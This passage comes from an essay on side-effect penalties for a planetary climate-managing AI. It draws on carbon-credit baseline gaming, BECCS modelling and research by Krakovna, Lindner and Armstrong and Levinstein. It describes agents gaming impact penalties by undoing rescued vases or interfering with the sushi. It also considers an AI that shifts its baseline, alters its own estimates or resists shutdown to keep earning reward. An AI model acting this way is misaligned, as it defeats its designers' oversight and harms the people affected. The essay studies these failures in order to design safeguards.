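|---|---|---|
| Pay for all land carbon | 480 ppm | Cropland |
| Pay only for carbon above the ground | Under 485 ppm | Grassland and shrubland |
| Forbid clearing of 95 per cent of forest | 499 ppm | Pasture, grassland and shrubland |
| Pay only for forest carbon | 514 ppm | Grassland and shrubland |
| Tax bioenergy instead | 530 ppm or more | Forest, if the tax is low |
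| No rule | 570 ppm | Forest |

Paying for forest carbon alone more than doubled the area of forest. But landowners planted many of the trees on grassland and shrubland, whose roots store a great deal of carbon, and disturbing those roots released it. A simple ban on clearing most existing forest did better. Zhao and colleagues found the same displacement in 2024. When only forest carbon earned money, forests gained 650 million hectares instead of 180 million, other natural land lost 315 million, and each hectare of new forest removed 60 per cent less CO2.

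The rule that pays only for carbon above the ground nearly matches the best result for CO2, coming within 5 ppm of it. It also leaves 65 per cent less shrubland than the full rule does. That hardly matters for the climate, but the animals that live in shrubland would lose most of their habitat.

Taxing bioenergy worked badly because it penalized a technology instead of the harm. A low tax hardly slowed forest clearing, while a high one effectively banned bioenergy and raised emissions from the energy system. Neither rate helped identify where crops could grow without destroying forest.

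### Why the models planned so much BECCS

The IPCC's database for its sixth assessment holds more than 600 pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C or 2 °C. Zhao and colleagues report that in these pathways, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removes an average of 360 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and 2100, about nine years of the world's emissions. *A deep dive into the modelling assumptions for biomass with carbon capture* (Butnar, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the actual amount at 1 million tonnes a year and the amount that scenarios call for by 2050 at 3 to 7 billion. The several-thousandfold expansion in the models results from a series of accounting choices that look reasonable.

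Modellers usually limit total emissions over the century, so a pathway can exceed the limit early and remove the excess later. They also discount future costs. At 5 per cent a year, a removal that costs $200 in fifty years counts as about $17 now, which makes closing a power station this decade look expensive by comparison. According to *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019), lowering the rate from 5 to 2 per cent would eliminate about 300 billion tonnes of net negative emissions from a pathway with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. Today's carbon price would rise from $21 to $55 a tonne, because more of the cuts would have to happen now.

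The models then count biomass as carbon-neutral. Plants take CO2 from the air, so the accounts record no emissions when a power station burns them and releases it again, and burying the CO2 takes the total below zero. The power station can sell electricity and also be paid for removing CO2. This accounting is fair for a grass that regrows within a year on already treeless land, but much less fair for wood. *A Statement by Scientists on BECCS* (2021) objects that, over the decades that matter for the climate, newly planted forests never store as much carbon as older ones.

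Most of what energy crops take from their surroundings has no price. *Mutual reinforcement of land-based carbon dioxide removal and international emissions trading*, a study using an IAM called EPPA, states that the model omits water use and biodiversity loss. Wise and colleagues assumed that current water supplies would continue indefinitely, and said that modeling water explicitly was perhaps the most important next step. Land rights are even harder to find in the models. Butnar and colleagues read the public documentation of six leading IAMs and could not tell whether or how the models accounted for social and institutional obstacles.

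For a long time, the models also included few other ways to remove CO2. Rickels, Merk and colleagues (2019) note in *(Mis)conceptions about modeling of negative emissions technologies* that most IAM studies included only tree planting and BECCS. A cost-minimizing model that must remove CO2 can use only the methods it includes.

Pricing land carbon corrects only part of this. In the GCAM model, a full price on land carbon cuts bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) from 540 to 360 billion tonnes. About 40 per cent of the remainder comes from burning crop residues, forestry waste and rubbish, which need hardly any extra land.

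### The dispute over BECCS

Anderson and Peters (2016) brought the issue to a wide audience in *Science*, pointing out that the scenarios typically needed energy crops on an area one to two times the size of India, while only one large demonstration plant existed. Later assessments give similar or larger areas. Chatham House, a British think-tank, cites 7.2 million square kilometres, about half of today's cropland, for the most BECCS-dependent of the illustrative pathways in the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C. In its 2019 land report, the IPCC gives up to 15 million square kilometres of additional land by 2100 in 2 °C scenarios. It also warns that removing 11.3 billion tonnes a year by 2050 could put up to 150 million more people at risk of hunger.

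Anderson and Peters called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments cut emissions slowly because they expect to use bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) later, and BECCS then fails, the world could warm by about 4 °C. Poor communities that emitted little would be hit hardest. Anderson and Peters did not want to abandon the technology, but thought that governments should plan as though it would not work at scale.

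The delay to net zero grows much faster than the shortfall in carbon capture and removal. In *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon*, which covers capture at fossil-fuelled plants as well as removals, the median 1.5 °C pathway reaches net zero in 2050 if everything works, in 2053 with a 10 per cent shortfall, and in 2092 with a 30 per cent shortfall.

Other researchers replied in letters to *Science* that this language would sideline useful options. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaigning website, they compared these options to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if it might not save the swimmer. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on future removals is more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might be invented in time. The life preserver comparison fits developing BECCS, which Anderson and Peters also accepted, and the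 torrent comparison fits cutting emissions more slowly because of it.

Modellers also point out that scenarios are not forecasts. Wise and colleagues called their own uniform world carbon price "obviously an unrealistic assumption", but one that was useful for analysis. The IPCC maintains that removals cannot replace deep cuts in emissions. Modellers also know the weaknesses of BECCS. The 50 climate and economic modellers surveyed by Rickels and colleagues rated it the most constrained of ten removal methods, mainly because it competes for land and other resources.

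This is a good defence of the modellers, who can see that a pathway covers twice the area of India and treat it as a warning. It is much less reassuring about an AI with the same objective and the power to buy land. The AI would have no reason to treat the cheapest pathway as a thought experiment unless somebody had built that caution into its instructions.

### How much removal fits on the planet

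Newer work increasingly starts from physical and ecological limits. *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal* (Deprez et al., 2024) first sets a precautionary area of land for energy crops and another for new forests. It then sets larger areas that carry medium, high and very high risk, and converts each area into tonnes of CO2. The order matters because an optimizer that starts with a target in tonnes will then find however much land the target requires. The thresholds rest partly on expert judgement, so they mark rising risk rather than exact points where harm begins.

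Chatham House reports that a review of the evidence put the likely range for BECCS at 0.5 to 5 billion tonnes a year after accounting for other sustainability aims. Scenarios for 2050 include 3 to 7 billion tonnes a year, so some exceed that range. Biodiversity may be a tighter limit than land area. *Managing Forests for Biodiversity Conservation and Climate Change Mitigation* cites one study in which BECCS on the scale that climate targets may need breaches a proposed safe limit for damage to ecosystems. In another, the spread of energy crops could cancel out what species gain from avoiding climate change.

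Underground storage looks less restrictive for BECCS alone. IEAGHG (2022), a research programme on carbon capture, cites the IPCC's estimate that there is room for about 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. That is more than 1.5 °C pathways need by 2100, although some regions may lack suitable rock. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) excludes risky sites, such as those prone to earthquakes or near towns, which reduces its estimate from nearly 12,000 billion tonnes to about 1,460 billion. Both estimates exceed the 360 billion tonnes from BECCS, but power stations and factories that capture fossil CO2 would use the same storage.

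Some modellers now limit biomass use directly. *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* caps biomass at 100 exajoules a year, roughly a sixth of the energy the world now uses, and every scenario uses the full allowance after 2050. That suggests biomass use would be higher without the cap, which restrains it in the absence of prices on its side effects. In GCAM, a similar cap cuts BECCS by more than half, to between 190 and 230 billion tonnes, and raises the carbon price on fossil fuels by 25 to 50 per cent.

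Plans that limit BECCS still include carbon removal. The third edition of State of CDR, a recurring assessment of carbon dioxide removal, describes scenarios in which governments act at once with the highest possible ambition. Removals in these scenarios still total 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2050 (range 6.5 to 13.3 billion). The methods now include crushed rock, charcoal in soils and ocean techniques, and the mix depends on limits to land and biomass. Some of the pressure on land will move to mines and the sea, where accounting for side effects is newer.

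### Corn ethanol and diesel cars

Real government policies have also moved harm across accounting boundaries. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires companies that sell petrol and diesel to use set amounts of biofuel, most of it ethanol from maize. When Congress expanded the programme in 2007, it required ethanol from new production facilities to have emissions at least 20 per cent below those of petrol, and told regulators to count indirect emissions from land-use change.

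Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared what happened between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened without the standard's expansion. They estimated that the expansion raised maize prices by 30 per cent and other crop prices by 20 per cent. Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of maize and kept or brought 2.1 million more hectares under crops overall. Fertilizer use rose by 3 to 8 per cent and water pollution from farms by 3 to 5 per cent. After adding carbon from the converted land, they concluded that the ethanol was no better for the climate than petrol and was probably at least 24 per cent worse.

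Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and several universities dispute the last finding, arguing that Lark and colleagues blamed ethanol for too much land conversion and overestimated how much carbon the soil lost. Argonne's own analysis puts the emissions of corn ethanol 44 to 52 per cent below those of petrol. The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe which fields farmers would have planted without the policy. Congress chose the right carbon emissions to count, but the result still depended on a contested model. Whichever side is right, that count excludes fertilizer in rivers.

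European governments encouraged people to buy diesel cars by basing car taxes on CO2. A diesel car usually emits less CO2 per kilometre than a comparable petrol car, but more nitrogen oxides, which include nitrogen dioxide and help to form fine particles and ozone. The European standard that began in 2009 allowed a diesel car to emit 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a petrol car 60. Ireland based its car taxes on CO2 from July 2008, and diesels went from under a third of new cars in 2007 to about 70 per cent in 2011. Many countries had also long taxed diesel fuel more lightly than petrol, which contributed to Europe's diesel boom.

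Manufacturers made the pollution worse by selling cars that met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, in Volkswagen's case through illegal software. Jonson, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars on air quality, public health and eutrophication in Europe*, attributed about 10,000 early deaths a year to nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans. About 5,000 of these deaths would have been avoided if the vehicles had met the legal limits on the road, and about 7,500 if diesels had been as clean as petrol cars. The difference of about 2,500 is due to the rules themselves, which let diesels pollute more than petrol cars.

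### Drawing the boundary

A designer can look for these gaps before an AI acts, using the same model the AI plans with. The first step is to ask who will produce whatever the plan stops producing, and where. If energy crops replace wheat on a million hectares, some of the missing wheat will come from higher yields and some from new fields, perhaps on another continent, and some people will eat less. The accounts should include at least the new fields and the people who eat less.

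The designer then lists the inputs that the plan uses heavily but does not pay for. To find them, the designer compares the plan with a run in which the AI does nothing, sees which physical quantities change most, such as areas of each type of land, river water, fertilizer and exhaust gases, and lists any that have neither a price nor a limit. For BECCS, the list would include soil carbon, water, habitat and land that people farm without legal title. For the car taxes, it would have included nitrogen oxides, which engineers already knew how to measure.

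Next, the designer reruns the plan with a price on each listed input in turn. If a modest price on water moves half the plantations, the designer should include water inside the boundary and choose its price carefully. If even a high price changes nothing, a rough figure will do. Even a rough price can prevent much of the harm. In GCAM, pricing land carbon at half the fossil rate prevented about three-quarters of the natural land loss that occurred with no price.

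A final run should price all the listed inputs together, because pricing forest carbon alone shifted the damage to grassland. The revised plan may rely on something new, so the designer has to remake the list and repeat the runs until no large unpriced change appears. The price for destroying something should also equal the price for restoring it. The biomass cap paper left forests out of its separate removal target for this reason, since a removal price above the emissions price could reward landowners for felling a forest and replanting it.

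The reruns can test only the effects that the model includes. EPPA cannot show what a price on water would do, and a model with no record of who farms which land will produce the same plan however much the designer values land tenure. Information about these effects has to come from hydrologists, ecologists and the people who live on the land. Until somebody adds it to the model, the designer has to check each proposed site for these effects separately.

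## Choosing the baseline for comparison

A designer can look for harms that an AI's goal doesn't account for by comparing the AI's plan with a baseline in which it does nothing. Designers can also choose other baselines, and each gives the AI different incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on agents in small simulated grid worlds.

### Sushi and vases on conveyor belts

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent began work. In one test world, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, moving one square each time the agent acts. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent receives a penalty for the change. Agents with this baseline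 took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal and leaves the dish alone. A second test world reveals a different problem. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. In the test, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, and put the vase back. If the penalty for an intact vase were 1 point a step (an invented figure), the agent would lose nearly 20 points by leaving the vase off the belt for the rest of the 20-step test, and it would avoid most of that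 loss by putting the vase back.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives the penalty for lifting the vase only once, in the same step as the reward. One step later, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline misses delayed harm if the agent compares only the present moment. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it eventually breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, because the agent's latest action did not cause the break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future both with and without the agent's latest action, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case. The vase breaks in one of these "inaction rollouts" and survives in the other, so the agent is penalized when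 it puts the vase on the belt. The rollouts give later differences less weight, which matters more for forests and ice sheets than for vases because the harm can take decades to appear. At a discount of 5 per cent a year, a harm fifty years away would keep only about 8 per cent of its weight.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Passes |
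| Inaction | Passes | Agent usually puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes |

The table gives results for relative reachability and attainable utility, two measures of change based on which states or goals the agent can still reach. Both passed every test with the stepwise inaction baseline, including a third test in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. One version of relative reachability also passed with the plain inaction baseline because it penalizes only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to escape. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed the box test with all three baselines.

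The tests were run under favourable conditions. The agents had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty, the team also tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agents could not see. The tests show that good settings exist in these small worlds, but a designer without that hidden score might not find them.

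### The same baselines on a planet

A starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the AI started, so a climate AI would be penalized for every change since then, including changes it had no part in. If a poor country were about to build roads and power lines, the AI would have a reason to prevent the construction.

An inaction baseline removes that reason but creates the vase problem. Closing coal plants cleans the air, so some people live who would have died in the baseline. Their survival counts as a deviation from that baseline, just as the intact vase did. After collecting its reward for cutting emissions, the AI could lower its penalty by letting the air get dirty again.

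The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive, but Lindner and colleagues point out that people sometimes want an agent to undo the effects of its actions. They describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Similarly, a climate AI might cut a road through a forest to install wind turbines. It would be penalized for the projected damage when it opened the road, and would then have no reason to close the road and replant it.

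Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what the agent is reversing. The open door and the forest road are only means of doing the task, so reversing them is good, but the intact vase and the clean air are results of the task, so reversing them defeats its purpose. None of the three baselines makes this distinction. An earlier proposal would permit all undoing and reward the agent for every moment the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent bad undoing may also make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks, such as keeping emissions low, also have no finishing point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

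Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, but in a car on a highway it probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that spills coffee in the car while driving on a winding road. The agent is not penalized for the spill, because in the baseline the car crashes and the coffee spills anyway. Similarly, if an AI balanced a national power grid and its baseline were a blackout, cutting off a single town would look harmless. Doing nothing would also be unsafe if it meant stopping solar geoengineering after years of use. Experts could instead write a safe default policy to serve as the baseline, such as running the grid as human operators did before. Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

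Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. But they note that if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again. A government whose climate AI failed to start would also do something else about emissions, such as raising a carbon tax or hiring a rival company. Setting the inaction baseline for a planetary AI therefore involves predicting political decisions.

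### Weather and other chaotic systems

Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they change the weather everywhere. If an AI builds one wind farm, the storms a few months later will differ from those that would have occurred without it, and some will hit different towns. Almost any action therefore counts as an enormous deviation under either inaction baseline.

According to Lindner and colleagues, this leaves no good setting for the penalty weight. With a high weight, the AI does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the AI can do ordinary work, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because an AI that predicts more consequences of its actions is penalized for more of them. Limiting its forecasting would be a poor remedy, since it needs forecasts to notice side effects at all.

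Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories. They describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they think it should not count as high impact, because many trivial events could have swung the vote and nobody could have predicted the result.

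To put this into a formula, they describe the world by a very large number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be one combination of values for these variables, X the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X the event that it is not. The penalty is the largest difference in probability:

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|.

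An action's impact can be measured as the change it makes to the probability of an outcome. Suppose a coastal city has a 4 per cent chance of a hurricane next year. If a wind farm leaves that chance unchanged, it has no impact on the city by this measure, even if a hurricane arrives that would otherwise have missed. If a scheme to cool the planet raises the chance of a failed monsoon from 10 to 15 per cent, its impact is 5 percentage points, whether or not the monsoon fails. (The numbers are invented.) Climate modellers make such comparisons by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

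The formula would need changing for this use. With billions of variables, every complete combination of values has a probability close to zero with or without the AI. An AI could therefore shift the monsoon while making only a tiny difference to the probability of any one combination. Comparing the variables one at a time or in small groups would detect the shift, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept that other versions of the formula may work.

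Lindner and colleagues raise two further doubts. Chaotic effects can show up even in coarse variables, such as the weather on a particular day. An advanced AI might also adopt finer variables to improve its predictions, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse they were. Comparing long-run probabilities deals well with a storm that happens to change course, but not with changes in the climate itself, because a climate AI is supposed to shift the probabilities of heatwaves and floods.

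### Carbon credits depend on a baseline

Carbon credits pay for the gap between a baseline and actual emissions. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, write the reduction a project achieves as

**reduction = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)**,

where the baseline is what would have happened without the project. This is an inaction baseline with the sign reversed. An impact penalty charges an AI for moving away from the baseline, while a credit pays the seller for moving below it. In both cases somebody has to estimate a world that never existed.

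A false baseline adds to global emissions when the buyer uses the credit to meet a target. If a factory sells a credit for a tonne it never cut, the buyer emits a tonne more than its target would otherwise allow, and no cut elsewhere offsets it.

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Governments expected it to pay mainly for cleaner energy, but by the start of 2008, more than half of the credits issued had gone to factories that destroyed a single waste gas.

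### The HFC-23 factories

The gas is HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the CDM's rules, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Factories in developing countries had been releasing HFC-23 into the air, while most producers in rich countries already destroyed it voluntarily. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calculated what the credits were worth to a typical factory.

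| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 produced | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 made as waste | 0.03 kg |
| CO2 equivalent | 351 kg |
| Credit revenue at €10 a tonne | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the waste | €0.09 |
| Net gain from credits | €3.42 |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | about €1.60 |

The destruction cost is based on a unit that handles 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year for €590,000, or about €0.25 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. The factory could sell the credit for each of those tonnes for €10. It could therefore earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product.

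Credits at these prices also made inefficiency profitable. The American chemical company DuPont had kept waste at its US plant as low as 1.3 per cent of output. At that rate, a factory would earn €1.52 in credits per kilogram of refrigerant. A factory with waste at 3 per cent of output earned about €2 more per kilogram.

The CDM's Executive Board saw the danger and allowed only existing factories to take part. It capped the refrigerant production for which a factory could claim credits at a past level. It also capped the rate of waste eligible for credits at the factory's lowest rate in a three-year historical period or 3 per cent of output, whichever was lower. DuPont had argued for a limit based on the best factories. The factories replied that they could not match DuPont's efficiency, and the Board compromised on 3 per cent.

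Wara found that reported waste rates in the baseline data averaged 2.99 per cent. This alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the Board had chosen 3 per cent as a rough average for such factories. Output in the baseline years also grew by about 50 per cent, although analysts had predicted 33 per cent. Wara could not tell whether the factories were responding to demand for refrigerant or preparing to claim more credits.

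Later data made an innocent explanation much less plausible. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for new rules, examined 163 monitoring reports. Waste rates had varied a good deal before crediting began, but afterwards most factories ran exactly at or just above the highest rate for which they could claim credits. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it had used up its yearly allowance of credits, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

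Two factories also produced less waste per tonne of refrigerant during periods when they had reached their limit and could claim nothing, and one got down to 1.1 per cent. These periods come close to showing the baseline directly, because the factories had the same equipment but earned no money from waste. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reported the same pattern and concluded that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real.

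Some factories did not take everything the rules allowed. In several years, two made less refrigerant than they could have claimed for, and a few factories let their waste rates fall below the limit. Their managers may have missed the opportunity or not wanted to use it, so the factories' record may understate what an AI would do in their place.

The World Bank had contracted to buy about 130 million tonnes of credits from two of the Chinese projects. It said there was not enough evidence for the allegations, according to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*. But Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that a UN panel confirmed the rules had major loopholes, and that the Executive Board suspended them in 2010. The Board's replacement rules cut HFC-23 credits by two-thirds but did not apply to crediting periods already under way. EIA, another campaign group, criticized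 this in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. Probst and colleagues note that most factories never used the new rules, because demand had collapsed and they stopped issuing credits.

Governments can influence a baseline too. China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent, which raised more than $2 billion. A law requiring factories to destroy the gas would have made destruction part of the baseline and ended the credits, so the government had a financial reason not to pass it. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while buyers of credits were on course to pay hundreds of millions.

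Factories in Russia sold credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme that left most supervision to the host country. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the factories raised their waste to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn credits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2 per cent of useful output to 16.9 per cent, without a matching increase in useful products. Schneider estimated that the Russian factories received 28 to 33 million credits too many, more than half of the 54 million they earned.

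In *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, Yeo (2015) explains that three of the four factories had safeguards that were later removed, and the fourth never had any. Russia also had little reason to check the credits, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already brought its emissions below its Kyoto target.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, defend the overall result of the CDM projects. They think the projects probably had little net effect on emissions, because conservative rules left almost as many genuine reductions uncredited as there were false credits. Even if they are right, the factories still had an incentive to make extra waste, and the two errors nearly cancelled out only by chance.

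### Forests and cookstoves

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects, which account for about a fifth of all credits ever issued. They included only studies that checked projects against a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project or an earlier period at the same factory. They estimate that 812 million of the 972 million credits did not represent real reductions.

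| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride destruction | 16% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Improved forest management, United States | No significant effect |
| Wind power, China | No significant effect |

The total counts "no significant effect" as zero, which could make it too low, since a study can fail to detect a small real effect. On the other hand, the estimates leave out some known problems, such as fires that release stored carbon and two projects claiming the same reduction. The HFC-23 figure is based on a handful of factories.

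A project that protects a forest earns credits for the trees that would otherwise have been lost. Developers usually estimated this loss from past deforestation in a reference area they chose themselves. A developer could choose an area where people were clearing forest quickly, and so claim credit for preventing losses that were never likely. Researchers have since compared the projects with statistically similar land. For 26 projects that two teams examined, one team found that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other found 18.5 per cent. The teams' estimates for individual projects agree only moderately, so they are better evidence about the whole group than about any single project.

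Verra, which certifies most credits of this kind, objected in 2023 that such studies overlook local causes of deforestation. This is a reasonable worry about a single project, but such errors should make some projects look better than they are and others worse. Most of the estimates instead fall far below the claims. Verra has since introduced a method in which it supplies the deforestation data for the baseline, so developers no longer choose their own reference areas.

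The American forest management projects went wrong even where nobody made up a baseline. California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for similar forests in the region. Landowners who had cut fewer trees than average for decades therefore earned credits for carbon that was already there, and many of them signed up. Probst and colleagues call this adverse selection. An AI that could choose where to work might likewise pick the places where the baseline was most mistaken in its favour.

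Cookstove projects give households stoves that burn less wood. In a randomized trial of one project in India, researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups used. About 40 per cent of the households with a new stove kept using the old one as well. A study of 51 projects found that only 10.9 per cent of the claimed emission reductions were likely to be real.

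Most of the overestimate comes from multiplying several generous assumptions. A developer estimates how often people use the new stove, how much wood it saves, and how much of that wood would not have grown back. If the developer overstates these by hypothetical factors of 1.5, 2 and 3, the project earns nine times as many credits as it should, although no single assumption is wildly wrong. Many projects rely on surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. One method from the certifier Gold Standard measures stove or fuel use with meters, and it had the lowest risk of overcrediting in the study.

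OGN's *Carbon offset markets face systemic failure after 25-year review* describes a broad 2025 review that also attributed the failure of most offset programmes to structural flaws. The review's main figures match those of Probst and colleagues, so it is not a separate measurement. Toetzke, one of Probst's co-authors, argued in a statement from his university (TUM, 2024) for keeping credits but limiting them to climate projects that are hard to finance in any other way. Verra and Gold Standard have already stopped accepting new wind farms in most countries.

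### Baseline rules under the Paris Agreement

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement sets up a UN carbon market to succeed the CDM. Its baseline standard took effect on 16 May 2025. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* requires every crediting baseline to lie below "business as usual", meaning the emissions to expect without the project. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an approach: the best available technology, a benchmark from the best-performing comparable activities, or the existing or historical emissions.
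2. Calculate baseline emissions with that approach.
3. Adjust the result downwards.
4. Make a separate, cautious estimate of business as usual.
5. Compare the two, and lower the baseline further if it is not already below business as usual.

Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market* gives the example of a first baseline adjustment of 10 per cent, followed by further cuts of at least 1 per cent over time. According to Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025), Martin Hession, who chaired the market's Supervisory Body, put the later cuts at 1 per cent a year and thought them consistent with the Paris Agreement. While the rules were still in draft, Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025) argued that the adjustment looked too small to be consistent with the Agreement.

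Suppose an HFC-23 factory could run at 1.3 per cent waste but had historically run at 3 per cent. A 10 per cent cut would lower its baseline to 2.7 per cent, and ten years of 1 per cent annual cuts would then bring it to about 2.4. The factory would still earn credits for nearly twice as much waste as it needed to make. A benchmark based on the best factories, as DuPont had proposed, would have started at 1.3. The choice of approach in step 1 can therefore matter far more than the adjustment in step 3.

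The fourth step could also catch the inflated record, but only if the person estimating business as usual knew that the factory could run more cleanly. The standard encourages shared baselines and default values because project developers can bias a baseline they calculate themselves.

Private certifiers are adopting similar rules. Gold Standard's *Requirements for baseline determination in methodologies* includes baselines below business as usual and a downward adjustment. Global Carbon Council's draft *GCC 2.0 Standard for setting baselines below Business-As-Usual (BAU)* (2026) cites the Article 6.4 standard. Global Carbon Council had accepted types of wind project that Verra and Gold Standard excluded. Its new baselines would reduce the credits each of these projects earns, but a wind farm that would have been built anyway could still earn credits for emissions cuts it didn't cause.

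### Keeping the baseline out of the optimizer's reach

A seller of carbon credits earns the same from adding a tonne to the baseline as from cutting a tonne of emissions, so a seller maximizing profit will do whichever is cheaper. Similarly, an AI with an impact penalty can lower the penalty by doing less damage or by shifting the baseline so that it already includes similar damage. For example, a plan to plant energy crops on a million hectares of farmland looks almost harmless if the baseline forecasts that drought would have ruined the farms anyway.

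An AI's own actions can distort each of the three baselines in a different way. A starting state can't be changed once it is in the past, but an optimizer that knows the date in advance can prepare for it, as the refrigerant factories may have done in the years before crediting. The stepwise inaction baseline starts from a world that the AI has already changed. If the rollouts miss a harm when the AI causes it, the harm becomes part of the baseline and the AI is never penalized for it. The full inaction baseline exists only as a prediction. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates its penalty from its own probability estimates, and they worry about what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that produces those estimates.

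Someone other than the optimizer should set the baseline, as the safest option, using data that the optimizer cannot affect. The baseline also has to be updated as technology improves, since one fixed in 2004 will be too generous by 2030 if factories everywhere have become cleaner. Updating it from the optimizer's own results would reward the optimizer for keeping its emissions high, so the updates should come from comparable factories or forests that it does not control. This works for a single project, but an AI that managed emissions worldwide would leave nothing unaffected to compare against. Its baseline would have to come from a model that people maintain and the AI cannot alter.

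## Measuring how far the world has been changed

Even with a baseline that the AI can't alter, the designer needs a deviation measure to put a number on the change. A large emissions programme changes millions of things, from the price of bread to the number of herons in a marsh. The measure can compare the actual world with the baseline item by item, or it can compare what an agent could still achieve in each.

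### Long lists of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, has to stop an AI before it takes control of the world, while any route to power would still disturb something on the list. Once in control, the AI could set every variable to whatever value it liked. They want millions or even billions of variables because a harmful plan would have to meet a condition for each one at the same time. The variables can be crudely defined. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange can be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even in a world where that wire carries only noise. But the designer has to leave out anything tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

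A list of physical quantities doesn't show which changes matter to people. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest scoring both worlds with a large set of utility functions, which are rules that rate how good a world is. In simplified form, the penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to any expected score:

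R = max |E(u given X) − E(u given ¬X)|, over every utility function u in the set.

One proposed measure of an AI's impact scores the world with a set of functions close to what people care about or might come to care about. If turning the AI on barely changes any of the scores, its impact is low.

### Reachability

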